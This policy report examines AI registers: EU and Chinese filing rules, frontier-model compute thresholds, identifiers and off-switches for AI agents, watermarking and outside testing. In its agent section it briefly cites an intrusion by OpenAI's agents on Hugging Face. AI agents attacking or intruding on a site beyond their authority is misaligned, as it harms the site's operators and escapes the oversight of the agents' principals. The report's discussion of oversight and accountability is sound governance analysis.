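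Registers also tend to arrive late. Some AI systems in the Canadian government date from 1994, about three decades before the government published its first register, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The Secretariat expects the register to help departments plan, reduce duplication and work more efficiently. These aims are reasonable, but they serve departments, which fits the finding that the entries focus on efficiency and give little help to people affected by a decision.

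The criticism that registers leave out policing is now only partly right. It was true of the early city registers, but Scassa counts 13 police-related entries in the Dutch register, including facial recognition and predictive policing. The US inventory for 2025 contained 50 uses of AI at the FBI, 27 of them for law enforcement, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. The Justice Department admits that it withheld some information but has not said how much. The US inventory still excludes military and intelligence systems, and outsiders have no count of them, whereas the number of secret patents is published.

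### The case for an incomplete list

Defenders of these registers can fairly reply that, without them, the public would probably not know about several of the gaps. The Dutch tax office counted its 84 algorithms as part of filling the register. The 44 US uses that dropped out of the strictest category could be identified because both years' lists were public. A later section considers whether publication changes what agencies do.

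A register is also useful to the government itself. Several Canadian departments have adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot from the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, and a register lets others find such a tool before they pay for their own. Ministers can also use a register to see how far the public service depends on a single supplier. According to the Dutch minister's letter, other governments, regulators and researchers increasingly use the Dutch register, which was originally meant to inform citizens. Officials are more likely to keep a register up to date if they need it for their own work than if they keep it only for the public.

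Some people also defend the lack of a legal duty to register. One argument, in Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes*, is that legislators should first decide what a duty is for and check that municipalities can meet it. The Dutch register has grown quickly without a legal duty, helped by repeated parliamentary motions that pushed ministries to set deadlines. According to its letter to the Tweede Kamer, the infrastructure ministry, for example, told each of its bodies to register all high-risk systems and at least one impactful algorithm in 2025, and the rest by 2026.

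The British figures point the other way, since records went from about six to 59 in the first full year after the mandate. But the mandate was not the only cause. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who was responsible for the rollout, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement among senior people does not make teams file at once, so officials drew up a plan for working with departments. The government then promised records by the end of 2025 for every qualifying tool that departments had identified by March of that year, and *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that it kept the promise. This is a real achievement, but each department drew up the list it was measured against.

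An outside check would deal with that weakness. In the United States, GAO, the audit office of Congress, compared the inventories of 23 civilian agencies with the rules and recommended that 15 of them correct theirs. The Dutch minister has asked the government's internal auditors to test whether the register is complete and accurate. Auditors could also look for purchased software by comparing the entries with invoices that finance departments already keep. The British policy is for public bodies to warn suppliers in the invitation to tender that they will publish this information. Under a stricter contract, a public body could withhold the final payment until the supplier has provided all the information the register requires.

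## What must companies register about their AI, and what more could they be made to register?

The EU has passed a law with a broad filing duty for private firms such as the one that scored Ana, but its database is not ready. China has run a filing system since 2022, and the office that receives the filing also decides whether the public may use the product. The United States briefly required developers of the largest models to report to the government, but ended the rule in January 2025.

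### What the EU database is meant to hold

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, such as sorting job applicants, judging creditworthiness, deciding benefit claims and policing. Article 71 requires the European Commission to set up and run a database of these systems. Article 49 and Annex VIII set out who must file and what they must file, as the table shows. The table follows the amended law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and leaves out two fields that legislators have deleted.

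| Who files, before sale or first use | What the entry contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider of a high-risk system | Contact details, trade name, purpose, data used and basic logic, status, countries, any certificate, declaration of conformity, instructions for use | Everyone |
| A provider that considers its listed system not to be high-risk | Contact details, trade name, purpose, the exemption it relies on, status | Everyone |
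| A public body that uses a high-risk system | Contact details, a link to the provider's entry, summaries of its impact assessments | Everyone |
| Any of these, for police, migration, asylum or border systems | A shorter entry | The Commission and certain national authorities |
| Those responsible for critical infrastructure systems | Whatever each country asks for | Whoever each country allows |

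A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Private businesses that only use someone else's system do not have to register, so the database would not list Ana's letting agent. The maker of the tool probably would have to register, because Annex III covers systems that evaluate creditworthiness. The Act's recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) mention housing among the services that people can be denied because of a credit score.

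Ana would learn the maker's address, the purpose of the tool and roughly what data it uses. The instructions for use might tell her more. Article 13 requires them to state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups, so a tenants' association could find an error rate in a document meant for landlords. The register has no field for complaints, incidents or customers. Ana would also have to find the entry. Once the high-risk rules apply, a business that uses such a system to help make a decision about her must tell her so, but it need not give her a link to the entry or its number.

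AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts is also missing, because Article 49 covers only the Annex III list. For critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity, the Act requires registration only "at national level". It doesn't specify what the entries must contain or who can read them, so the lists could differ between the 27 member states, and some could be secret.

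The closed section is the largest deliberate gap. Its entries do not describe a system's data or logic, and police forces and border agencies do not have to summarise their impact assessments. The traveller whom Canadian officers took aside could find an entry listing 28 collections of personal data, but at an EU border she would find no entry. Police can fairly object to publishing details that help people evade a system, but that justifies withholding particular fields, and the Act hides even the names. Articles 49 and 71 do not require the Commission to publish the number of closed entries either.

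### The fight over systems that companies exempt themselves

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, or only prepares for a human assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, and no authority has to approve the decision.

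Suppose one company sells software that converts CVs into a standard layout and another sells software that ranks applicants. Both might claim an exemption by describing their product as a preparatory tool. The first is probably right, but the second is almost certainly wrong, because ranking people by their personal data is profiling. If both have to register, an official can notice the word "ranks" next to the claimed exemption and open a file. Article 80 of the Act provides for authorities to use the database this way when they choose what to check. Without the entries, the official would have to learn about the ranking tool from a rejected applicant, who probably doesn't know it exists.

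On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this registration duty in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators attacked it as a possible enforcement loophole, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. The EU's data protection authorities also advised against it in a joint opinion in January 2026.

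Registration was the only step that let others see, without asking, that a company had classified its product as low-risk. The law treats the product as low-risk only if that classification is correct, and the company saves a great deal of work by choosing the lighter category. The companies' objection was still reasonable, since they would be filling in forms about products the law treats as low-risk and would appear in a database labelled high-risk.

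Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, restored the duty in a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. Companies would have to supply less information, according to Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*. Parliament approved the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and it entered into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Digital Policy Alert.

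The adopted text, on EUR-Lex, leaves Article 49 unchanged but deletes points 7 and 9 of Section B of Annex VIII. Point 7 required a short summary of why the provider considered its system exempt, and point 9 required a list of the countries where it sold the system. According to Recital 22, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, registration is "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but should be more proportionate. The provider must still write a full assessment before launch and show it to a national authority on request.

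So the campaigners won on the principle but lost two of the more useful fields. Without point 7, outsiders can see which exemption a company claims but not its reasons, which are what a journalist or rival could dispute. Dropping the field saves the company very little work, because it still has to write the assessment that the field summarised in a few sentences. The loss of point 9 mostly hurts regulators. An official in Lisbon can no longer filter the list by country to check the self-exempted systems on sale in Portugal.

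After the amendment, Article 49(4) still requires providers of police and border systems to file point 9, which no longer exists. It has never required them to file point 6, the exemption they rely on. Even the few officials with access to the closed section will therefore see that a company has exempted a tool for assessing asylum claims, for example, but will have to write to the company to find out on what ground.

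The penalties also differ. A provider that fails to register a high-risk system risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Act's list of fines does not cover the duty to register a self-exempted system, which leaves the penalty to national law. The 2026 amendment changes this only for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises itself, where the Office may fine a company for breaking any applicable provision of the Act. These are mainly systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model and systems that form part of very large online platforms.

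### A duty with nowhere to file

The amendment postponed most of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But the amendment postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. The registration duty is in Section 5, so it kept its original date of 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert lists it as formally applicable since then. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, pointed out that, on this reading, companies might already have to register.

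In December 2026, a regulator would have trouble enforcing the duty to register high-risk systems, because the test for whether a system is high-risk would not yet be in force. That test is in Article 6, which belongs to the postponed Section 1. Companies could not comply early either, because the Commission would establish the database only in the second half of 2027, according to Henning.

In August 2026 the European Commission had a website titled *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, marked "POC", presumably for proof of concept. In a short welcome text, the Commission promised a comprehensive view of AI across the EU, but the site had no entries. The EU database therefore holds nothing that the public can use, more than two years after the Act became law.

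The register will also be incomplete when it opens. Under the amended Article 111, systems already on the market before the high-risk rules apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, told Tech Policy Press that this gives companies an incentive to launch their riskiest products early (*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Ana's screening tool might never appear in the register if its maker launched it in 2026 and did not change its design. Lawyers will probably dispute whether retraining the model on newer court records counts as a significant change.

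### China: a register that works as a gate

China's filing system started with recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see in a news feed or shop. Since March 2022, companies have had to file any such algorithm that has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials read the phrase broadly enough to include shopping apps and the systems that send out food couriers. In 2023 the government extended the duty to deepfake tools and then to generative AI services for the public. Generative AI services soon had to make a second, much more demanding filing as well.

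| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Within 10 working days of launch | Before launch, in practice |
| What officials receive | The company's identity, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment of its risks | Sources of training data, rules for labelling it, blocked keywords, test questions and results, and access to the model |
| What the public sees | Name, company, filing number, a short description of how it works | Name of the model, company, province, date, filing number |
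| Published entries | Well over 1,000 by mid-2024 | 302 at the end of 2024, more than 600 by November 2025 |

The figures come from the CAC's announcements. The CAC publishes new entries in batches, so the totals at the end of 2026 are higher. The second column's totals leave out the lighter local registration that companies go through when they build an app on someone else's filed model.

The Chinese system is better designed than the European one in one respect. A company must display its filing number on its website or app, and for recommendation algorithms it must also link to the public entry. A user can therefore get from the product to the record in a few seconds. But the record contains little information, and a chatbot's public entry is just a line in a list, with no error rate or test results.

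Officials see far more. A technical standard from February 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, required a generative AI company to show that it had a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk. Its model had to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it ought to refuse. It could refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of ordinary questions, including ones about Chinese history and politics, so a model that refused everything would fail. Officials then test the model themselves, in the rounds of testing that ChinaTalk described.

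The list of risks includes political ones as well as those any regulator might care about, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. Its first category is breach of "core socialist values", which includes content that could undermine the state's authority. A developer that files is therefore showing both that its product is safe and that it will keep to the government's line.

Legally, this is filing rather than licensing, and the Chinese term, *bei'an*, means placing something on record. In practice, a company that doesn't file cannot offer its chatbot to the public, and intermediaries help enforce this. In August 2023, shortly before the generative AI rules took effect, Apple removed many ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store and told at least one developer that its app lacked the necessary permits. This restriction is close to the main enforcement measure that McKernon and colleagues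 propose, a rule that businesses may use only registered models, and it seems to work well in getting companies to file.

China's system has most of the elements of accountability, as Bovens defines it, that the Western registers lack. Companies must explain themselves to a forum that asks questions and runs tests, and they face real consequences. However, the forum answers to the government, and loyalty is part of what it judges. The system also does little for individuals. A company offering a tenant-screening tool that letting agents use internally probably would not have to file at all, because the tool does not shape public opinion.

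### Registers of the most capable models

The EU database and the Chinese filings mostly cover products and services. Other proposals concern the underlying models. In July 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for national registries in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They argued that governments could not sensibly decide how to regulate large models without knowing who was building them or what the models could do. A model would have to be registered before it could be put to use, and the sensitive details would stay confidential.

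Hadfield also contributed to the register design that McKernon and colleagues published in 2024. Its fields cover the model's architecture (its basic structure) and size, the computing power and data used in training, and the results of safety evaluations, where reliable ones exist.

The EU has passed similar rules for general-purpose models, and the US issued a similar order in 2023. The table compares both with the proposal.

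| Fact about the model | McKernon and colleagues | EU AI Act | US executive order, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it exists, and who made it | Filed | Notified to the Commission within two weeks; the Commission publishes a list | Reported |
| Size and architecture | Filed | In the company's documents, on request | Not specifically asked for |
| Training data | Filed | Public summary; detail on request | Not specifically asked for |
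| Safety test results | Filed | In the company's documents, on request | Reported |
| Protection of the weights against theft | Left to other rules | The company must ensure it, but it is not part of the notification | Reported |

The EU rule in the first row applies to models "with systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. Under Article 52, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, and the Commission can add a model on its own initiative if the company does not notify it. The published list may leave out trade secrets, and the Act does not specify what else it must contain. European developers must already document most of what McKernon and colleagues want filed, but they keep the documents until an official knows enough to ask for them.

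In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry, to make developers report the training of very large models, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making this a regular quarterly report, which it expected to affect no more than 15 companies. The department never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The inventory of the government's own AI, which is required by Acts of Congress, continued under Trump.

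Since then, states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It creates no central list, so readers have to check each company's website. New York's RAISE Act sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report on them every year. The office will probably need some kind of register to know which developers it oversees. Both laws also require developers to report incidents, which a later section covers. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers to submit advanced models to an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy before release, with fines of at least $1 million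 a day. This would in effect combine a register with a test, which is close to the Chinese model.

### Why lawmakers count operations, and what they miss

All these rules need a threshold to separate the models that must register from the thousands that don't have to. Most base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The EU presumes that a model is high-impact if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The US order and the California law set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

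A company can estimate the figure before it starts training. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters afterwards. The total is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

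6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

So Llama 3.1 was nearly four times over the European line and well under the American one.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model five months later. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did better than Llama 3.1 on most tasks and came close to the leading American models, yet a register that relied on the threshold alone would have listed Llama 3.1 and left out V3.

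Besides designing models efficiently, developers can stay under the compute threshold by training a small model on a large one's answers, since the large model's training need not count fully towards the small one's total. They can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work. A fixed threshold also catches more non-frontier models as chips become cheaper.

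Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend training compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. This modest claim holds up because compute is the only figure that a company knows before training and that an outsider can roughly check, for instance against the chips the company has bought. Tests of what a model can do are more relevant, but they come later, and a company can influence the results by choosing how hard it tries to draw out the model's abilities.

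The EU combines a compute threshold with an assessment of capabilities and impact. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it, and a company above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission must also amend the threshold when technology makes it outdated. A register like this would have missed DeepSeek V3 at release but could have added it within weeks, provided that somebody at the AI Office was testing new models and had the authority to act. Compute doesn't help find tools like Ana's, because a formula that adds up a few court records needs almost no computing power, yet it can lead to people losing their homes. Such systems have to be registered based on their use, as under Annex III.

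### Burden, leaks and barriers to entry

Companies object most often to the cost, and the Commission accepted the point when it proposed to stop registering self-exempted systems. The objection is weak for frontier models, because the American rule would have affected at most 15 companies, all of which spend enormous sums on training and know their own parameter counts. The objection is stronger for a ten-person firm with a product on the Annex III list. But most of that firm's costs come from assessing its risks and documenting its tests, which the Act requires whether or not a database exists. Copying a dozen facts into a web form adds little work. Keeping them up to date adds more, though an office could reduce it by letting companies send updates automatically from their own records.

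Leaks are a better reason to be careful. A thief who stole the safety test results of every leading developer would learn which model is easiest to misuse, and public bodies do lose files, as the British Library did. The risk depends on what the register contains. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Department of Energy demand the weights themselves, which would be the most dangerous thing to lose, but a register does not need them. It could hold the model's name, maker, compute, release date and a hash of each document, while the developer keeps the documents until an authority needs them. An official could then tell whether a company had rewritten its safety report after an accident, and a thief would get very little. Officials would see less by default, though, so they would have to make a habit of asking for documents.

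The third objection is that registration protects established companies, because newcomers lack the lawyers to deal with it. A high threshold removes much of this problem for frontier models, since a start-up that can pay for 10^26 operations has substantial funds. The worry is more serious if registration decides who may sell. Under the rule that businesses may use only registered models, an office that is slow to process forms, or has a reason to delay a particular firm, can keep a competitor out without refusing it. The Chinese filings show how easily recording a product can become approving it.

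A legislature can word a registration law to keep officials from using it to block a model's release. An entry could take effect as soon as the company submits a complete form, with an automatic receipt and number, so that officials could not hold it back. They could still check the facts afterwards, demand corrections and fine a company for false information. Removing an entry, which would take the model off the market, could require a published decision that the company can challenge in court. Under this design, officials could not stop a dangerous model before release. If legislators want officials to have that power, they should grant it openly in a licensing law, with its own tests and right of appeal, so that developers know they are applying for permission and the public knows who gave it.

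## How could someone check an AI agent or its output against a public record?

A register of models does not help someone who has only a web request or a picture and wants to know where it came from. More people are in that position now. According to Cloudflare figures that Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite, less than half of internet traffic now comes from humans, and requests from AI agents have risen by more than 1,700 percent.

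### From a booking to an operator

Suppose an AI agent books 60 rooms at a small hotel for one weekend and nobody turns up. The owner wants to bill whoever sent the agent, but her server log shows only the booking times and an internet address belonging to a large cloud company. She needs four things to trace the bookings to the operator.

| Step | What it takes | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
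| The agent shows an identifier with each booking | A common format, and a place where websites look for it | The log leads to the cloud company and stops there |
| The website checks that the identifier is genuine | A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce | Anyone can copy another agent's number |
| The website queries a register | An office that links the key to a person or company and marks cancelled entries | The signature proves only that the same stranger has come back |
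| The owner obtains a name | A rule on who may ask, and on what grounds | Either nobody can find the operator, or everybody can follow the agent's user around |

An identifier can also limit what an agent does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that have a narrow scope, expire, and cannot be passed to another agent. A credential that allowed two rooms until Sunday would have let the hotel's website refuse the third. The document also proposes that model developers report material changes to a model, agent developers build the system that issues credentials, and businesses that use agents renew the credentials after such changes.

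### Hadfield's case for registration

Gillian Hadfield, one of the three people who proposed a national model registry in 2023, makes the fullest argument for registering agents too, in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). Hadfield starts with lawsuits. People can use company registration to find out whom to sue, but agents have no equivalent. Hadfield argues that even if the user who sent an agent is responsible, a hotel that dealt with the agent has no way to find that user. The agents on sale in mid-2025 left a trail, because users had to enter their own name and card details for every purchase, but developers are trying to build agents that work for days without their users.

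Hadfield therefore wants legislatures to require a public link between each agent and an accountable person or company. Her model register would be confidential to the government, but the agent register has to be public so that a business such as a hotel can use it. She would also require businesses to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, as employers must check that a new worker may legally work. Cancelling an agent's registration would then work as an off-switch, because businesses would have to turn the agent away. Legislators may one day let agents own property and face lawsuits in their own names, as proposals in Argentina's congress and in Delaware would do. Hadfield thinks this would make a register essential, along with assets or insurance to pay claims.

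The off-switch works only on agents that need something from an honest business, such as a room or a bank account. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu argue for identifiers by citing the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The hotel's dispute is a better argument for a register, because an intruding agent has no reason to carry an identifier, and investigators traced these agents to OpenAI anyway.

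Other proposals differ mainly in what the number is attached to and why anyone would want one. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains that agents are hard to count because a single task may involve dozens of copies, each copy can change separately, and some exist for only seconds. *How to Count AIs* (2026) instead proposes registering an "A-corp", a company that people own and agents run. Agents would have to show the company's credentials in significant transactions, businesses would have to verify them, and normally only investigators would learn which person was behind the company.

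*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) relies more on incentives. Basic registration gives an agent a number, and standard registration records its attributes in exchange for legal protections. Full registration requires the owner to post a bond, a sum set aside to pay claims. The hotel's owner would probably prefer the bond to a name, since the named person may have no money. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an identifier alone shows only that some agent took part, and proposes binding each agent to a legal person and to the documents that define its authority.

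A workshop that Hadfield hosted with the Center for AI Safety in August 2026 produced a design that gives more weight to privacy. Each agent would register with a third party and receive a pseudonymous identifier. The scheme is "pairwise", meaning that an agent shows a different identifier to each business, so two hotels cannot use it to match their records of the same customer. The register would also hold a profile of the agent, covering its underlying model, its tests, its user and the limits of its authority. A business could ignore the register, confirm that an identifier exists, or ask for parts of the profile. A neutral keeper would release the most sensitive data only through a legal process.

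Companies could adopt the workshop's design immediately because it needs no new law. However, voluntary checks do not provide an off-switch, because an operator with bad intentions can still send an unregistered agent to businesses that do not check. Hadfield's article acknowledges that private schemes bind only their members.

### Forged, hidden and homemade agents

A signature proves that an agent's operator holds a certain key, but not that the operator's description of the agent is true. Google's protocol for communication between agents uses an "Agent Card", a small file that gives the agent's name, address and skills. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that operators write these cards themselves and no outsider confirms them, so a dishonest operator can publish false information. A website also can't recognise an agent by its behaviour, because the same instruction may lead to different actions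 each time. Somebody therefore has to check the operator before issuing the agent an ID number, as a bank checks a customer before opening an account. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a way to do this with a cryptographic proof that the agent's owner is a real legal person, without revealing who the owner is. A business dealing with the agent, such as a hotel, would still need someone who can reveal the owner's identity.

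Many agents will show a business nothing it could check against a register. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, explains that some agents sign their requests, while others work inside the customer's browser, where a business sees only an ordinary logged-in customer. He advises businesses to put safeguards on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the transaction. A hotel could ask for a deposit on any booking of more than five rooms, whether a person or an agent makes it. This rule needs no register and would have prevented most of the loss.

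Open models weaken any scheme further, because anyone can download the weights of a capable model, run an agent on a rented machine and leave out the identifier. No office can switch that copy off, but banks, websites and cloud companies can refuse to serve it, which is why Hadfield and *How to Count AIs* both put a duty on the businesses that agents deal with. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu warn that agents shut out of the banking system may move to cryptocurrencies, where nobody checks identity.

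Checking agents against a central register could compromise privacy. If websites had to query the register at every visit, its operator would have a record of what each person's agents did. Publishing the register's keys and a list of cancelled ones avoids most of this problem, because websites can then check signatures themselves. The register's staff learn of a visit only when someone asks for a name.

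### What states have adopted

China has gone furthest, publishing seven technical documents on 26 June 2026 on how agents identify, find and work with each other. Under the procedure in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”* (2026), a registration service verifies an agent, opens an account for it and issues it a unique code and credentials. The service can later suspend, restore or revoke them, and two agents must check each other's identity before they interact. The first batch covered more than 2,000 agents in key industries, according to Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), which relied on the state broadcaster. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that the documents are only guidance for now, but that the standards agency plans to make the identity code mandatory after trials. The ministry's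 explanation covers trust between agents and does not describe a way for a member of the public to look up an operator.

Estonia's prime minister announced digital identities for AI agents in June 2026. Ilves (2026) writes in *Built for Delegation* that the country only means to extend its existing system for delegating authority, not to give bots legal rights, as some of the press reported. The identities are meant to let people use an assistant without handing it all their rights and data, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*. For example, people could let an assistant view records without paying bills, or pay only up to a set amount.

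By October, Estonia's draft allowed one agent code per individual, linked to that person in a shared register that the authorities could check, but companies would have to wait. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that Cybernetica, a firm that helped to build Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of objections and that no ministry approved the draft by the deadline. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica argued that a register entry does not make an agent secure. He said the agent would also need a way to prove its identity and sign documents that is as strong as the national ID card, and that giving broad powers to an agent with a weaker one could lower security overall. ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent's leash in the receiving system* notes that the data protection regulator questioned what an entry could prove.

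The cabinet nevertheless approved the bill on 12 November as an amendment to the Public Information Act (Teige, 2026, *Estonia’s Code for AI*), but it still has to pass parliament. The objections seem sound, because a single code per person shows whose agent acted but not which one, and a code alone can be copied. A separate state project, RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, may provide the missing verification. It studies how a public office can verify an agent's authority before acting on its request.

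The United States has only proposals. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal register of trusted agents and a rule requiring agents to act in their users' interests, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Doug Cossa, a senior intelligence official, acknowledged in August that even the government's own agents lack a common system, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports. In most countries, then, the hotel's owner could not complete the first step in the table.

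### Marks in pictures and text

AI-generated content can carry a record of its origin. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text so that a machine can detect them. This applies from August 2026, with extra time for systems already on sale. China has required visible and hidden labels since September 2025, and the hidden label names the service that made the file. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to offer the public a free tool that checks whether an image, video or recording came from their own system.

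Someone can check a file's provenance record, a signed note inside the file that lists the program that made it and any later edits. Camera makers, software firms and AI companies have agreed on a common format for these notes, called C2PA. A forger cannot alter the note without breaking the signature, but a screenshot does not carry the note, and many websites remove it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real.

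A watermark is harder to remove because it sits in the content itself. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for text. Before the model picks each token, a secret key splits the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the program makes the model more likely to choose green tokens. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can count the green tokens. In 200 tokens written by a person, it should find about 100 green ones, give or take 7, so a count of 140 would occur by chance roughly once in 100 million texts. Rewriting weakens the watermark. In a follow-up, the same group found that after thorough paraphrasing by people, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average, at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. It could therefore still catch a rewritten essay, but a rewritten product review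 would be too short.

Anyone who has the key for detecting a watermark can also learn how to fake or remove the watermark, so companies keep the key secret and the public has to trust each company's own detection tool. A person with a suspicious image has to try every company's tool. If none of them finds a watermark, the image may still have come from an open model whose user switched watermarking off.

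Detectors that look for signs of AI in unmarked content are much less reliable. OpenAI's text classifier, released in January 2023, caught 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text. Suppose a university ran it on 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. It would flag 26 of the AI-written essays and 81 human-written ones, so about three in four accused students would be innocent. OpenAI withdrew the classifier within six months. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven other detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors flagged about 61 percent of the essays as AI-written.

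Newer detectors do better on data their makers choose, but those results are a poor guide to how well they detect fakes in circulation. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) collected fakes that were circulating on social media in 2024 and tested leading open-source detectors on them. Compared with older test sets, a standard accuracy score fell by 50 percent for video, 48 percent for sound and 45 percent for images. Governments have funded detection research, notably through the US defence research agency DARPA, but a detector's score is a reason to investigate and should never settle a case by itself.

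### A test that the developers cannot see

The detectors' results show why a state might want its own test collection. The best example is NIST's face recognition testing, which began in 2000. A developer sends NIST a compiled program without the source code, and NIST runs it on its own computers against photographs from government files, such as visa applications, border crossings and police mugshots. The photographs never leave NIST, so developers cannot train on them. NIST publishes the results under each developer's name.

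A face recognition program gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and treats any pair above a threshold as the same person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, tested 189 programs from 99 developers on 18 million photographs of 8 million people to see whether error rates differed between groups. In one-to-one matching, many programs confused African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. At the upper end, a program that wrongly matched one in 10,000 pairs of white strangers would wrongly match one in 100 pairs of Black strangers. The most accurate programs had much smaller gaps, and several Chinese programs had no such gap for East Asian faces, so developers could not claim that large gaps were unavoidable.

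NIST released these results in December 2019. The next month, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family after a face recognition search wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter. The police system used programs from two companies that NIST had tested. No rule required the police to read the results, and NIST's photographs were better than the blurred shop video. Williams sued, and the test gave his lawyers and campaigners a neutral source to quote. The lawsuit led the city to pay him $300,000 in 2024 and agree that police would not arrest anyone on a face recognition result alone.

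If NIST mislabelled some of its secret test photographs, every developer would score lower and none could find the mistake. But publishing the collection would ruin it as a test, because developers could tune their systems to it. With language models this can happen by accident, because developers train them on text from across the web, which includes published test questions. Even when a test is kept secret, its funder may have access to it. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI wrote to test models, and had access to most of the problems and answers.

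NIST's other long-running test programme, for search engines, handles this conflict by changing the questions every year. Each year since 1992, its staff have written new questions, scored everyone's results and then released the questions and answers, so anybody can dispute last year's marking while this year's questions are still unseen. A housing regulator could do the same for tools like the one that scored Ana. It might hold 1,000 sample applications, publish 100 from the start, and each year release 300 old ones and replace them. The 600 or so that stay would make scores comparable from one year to the next. The regulator could also spot tools tuned to the published applications, because they would do much better on those than on the secret ones. The expense would be in writing realistic new applications every year. An independent auditor should see the whole set while part of it is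 still secret.

### Lists of known images and known judgments

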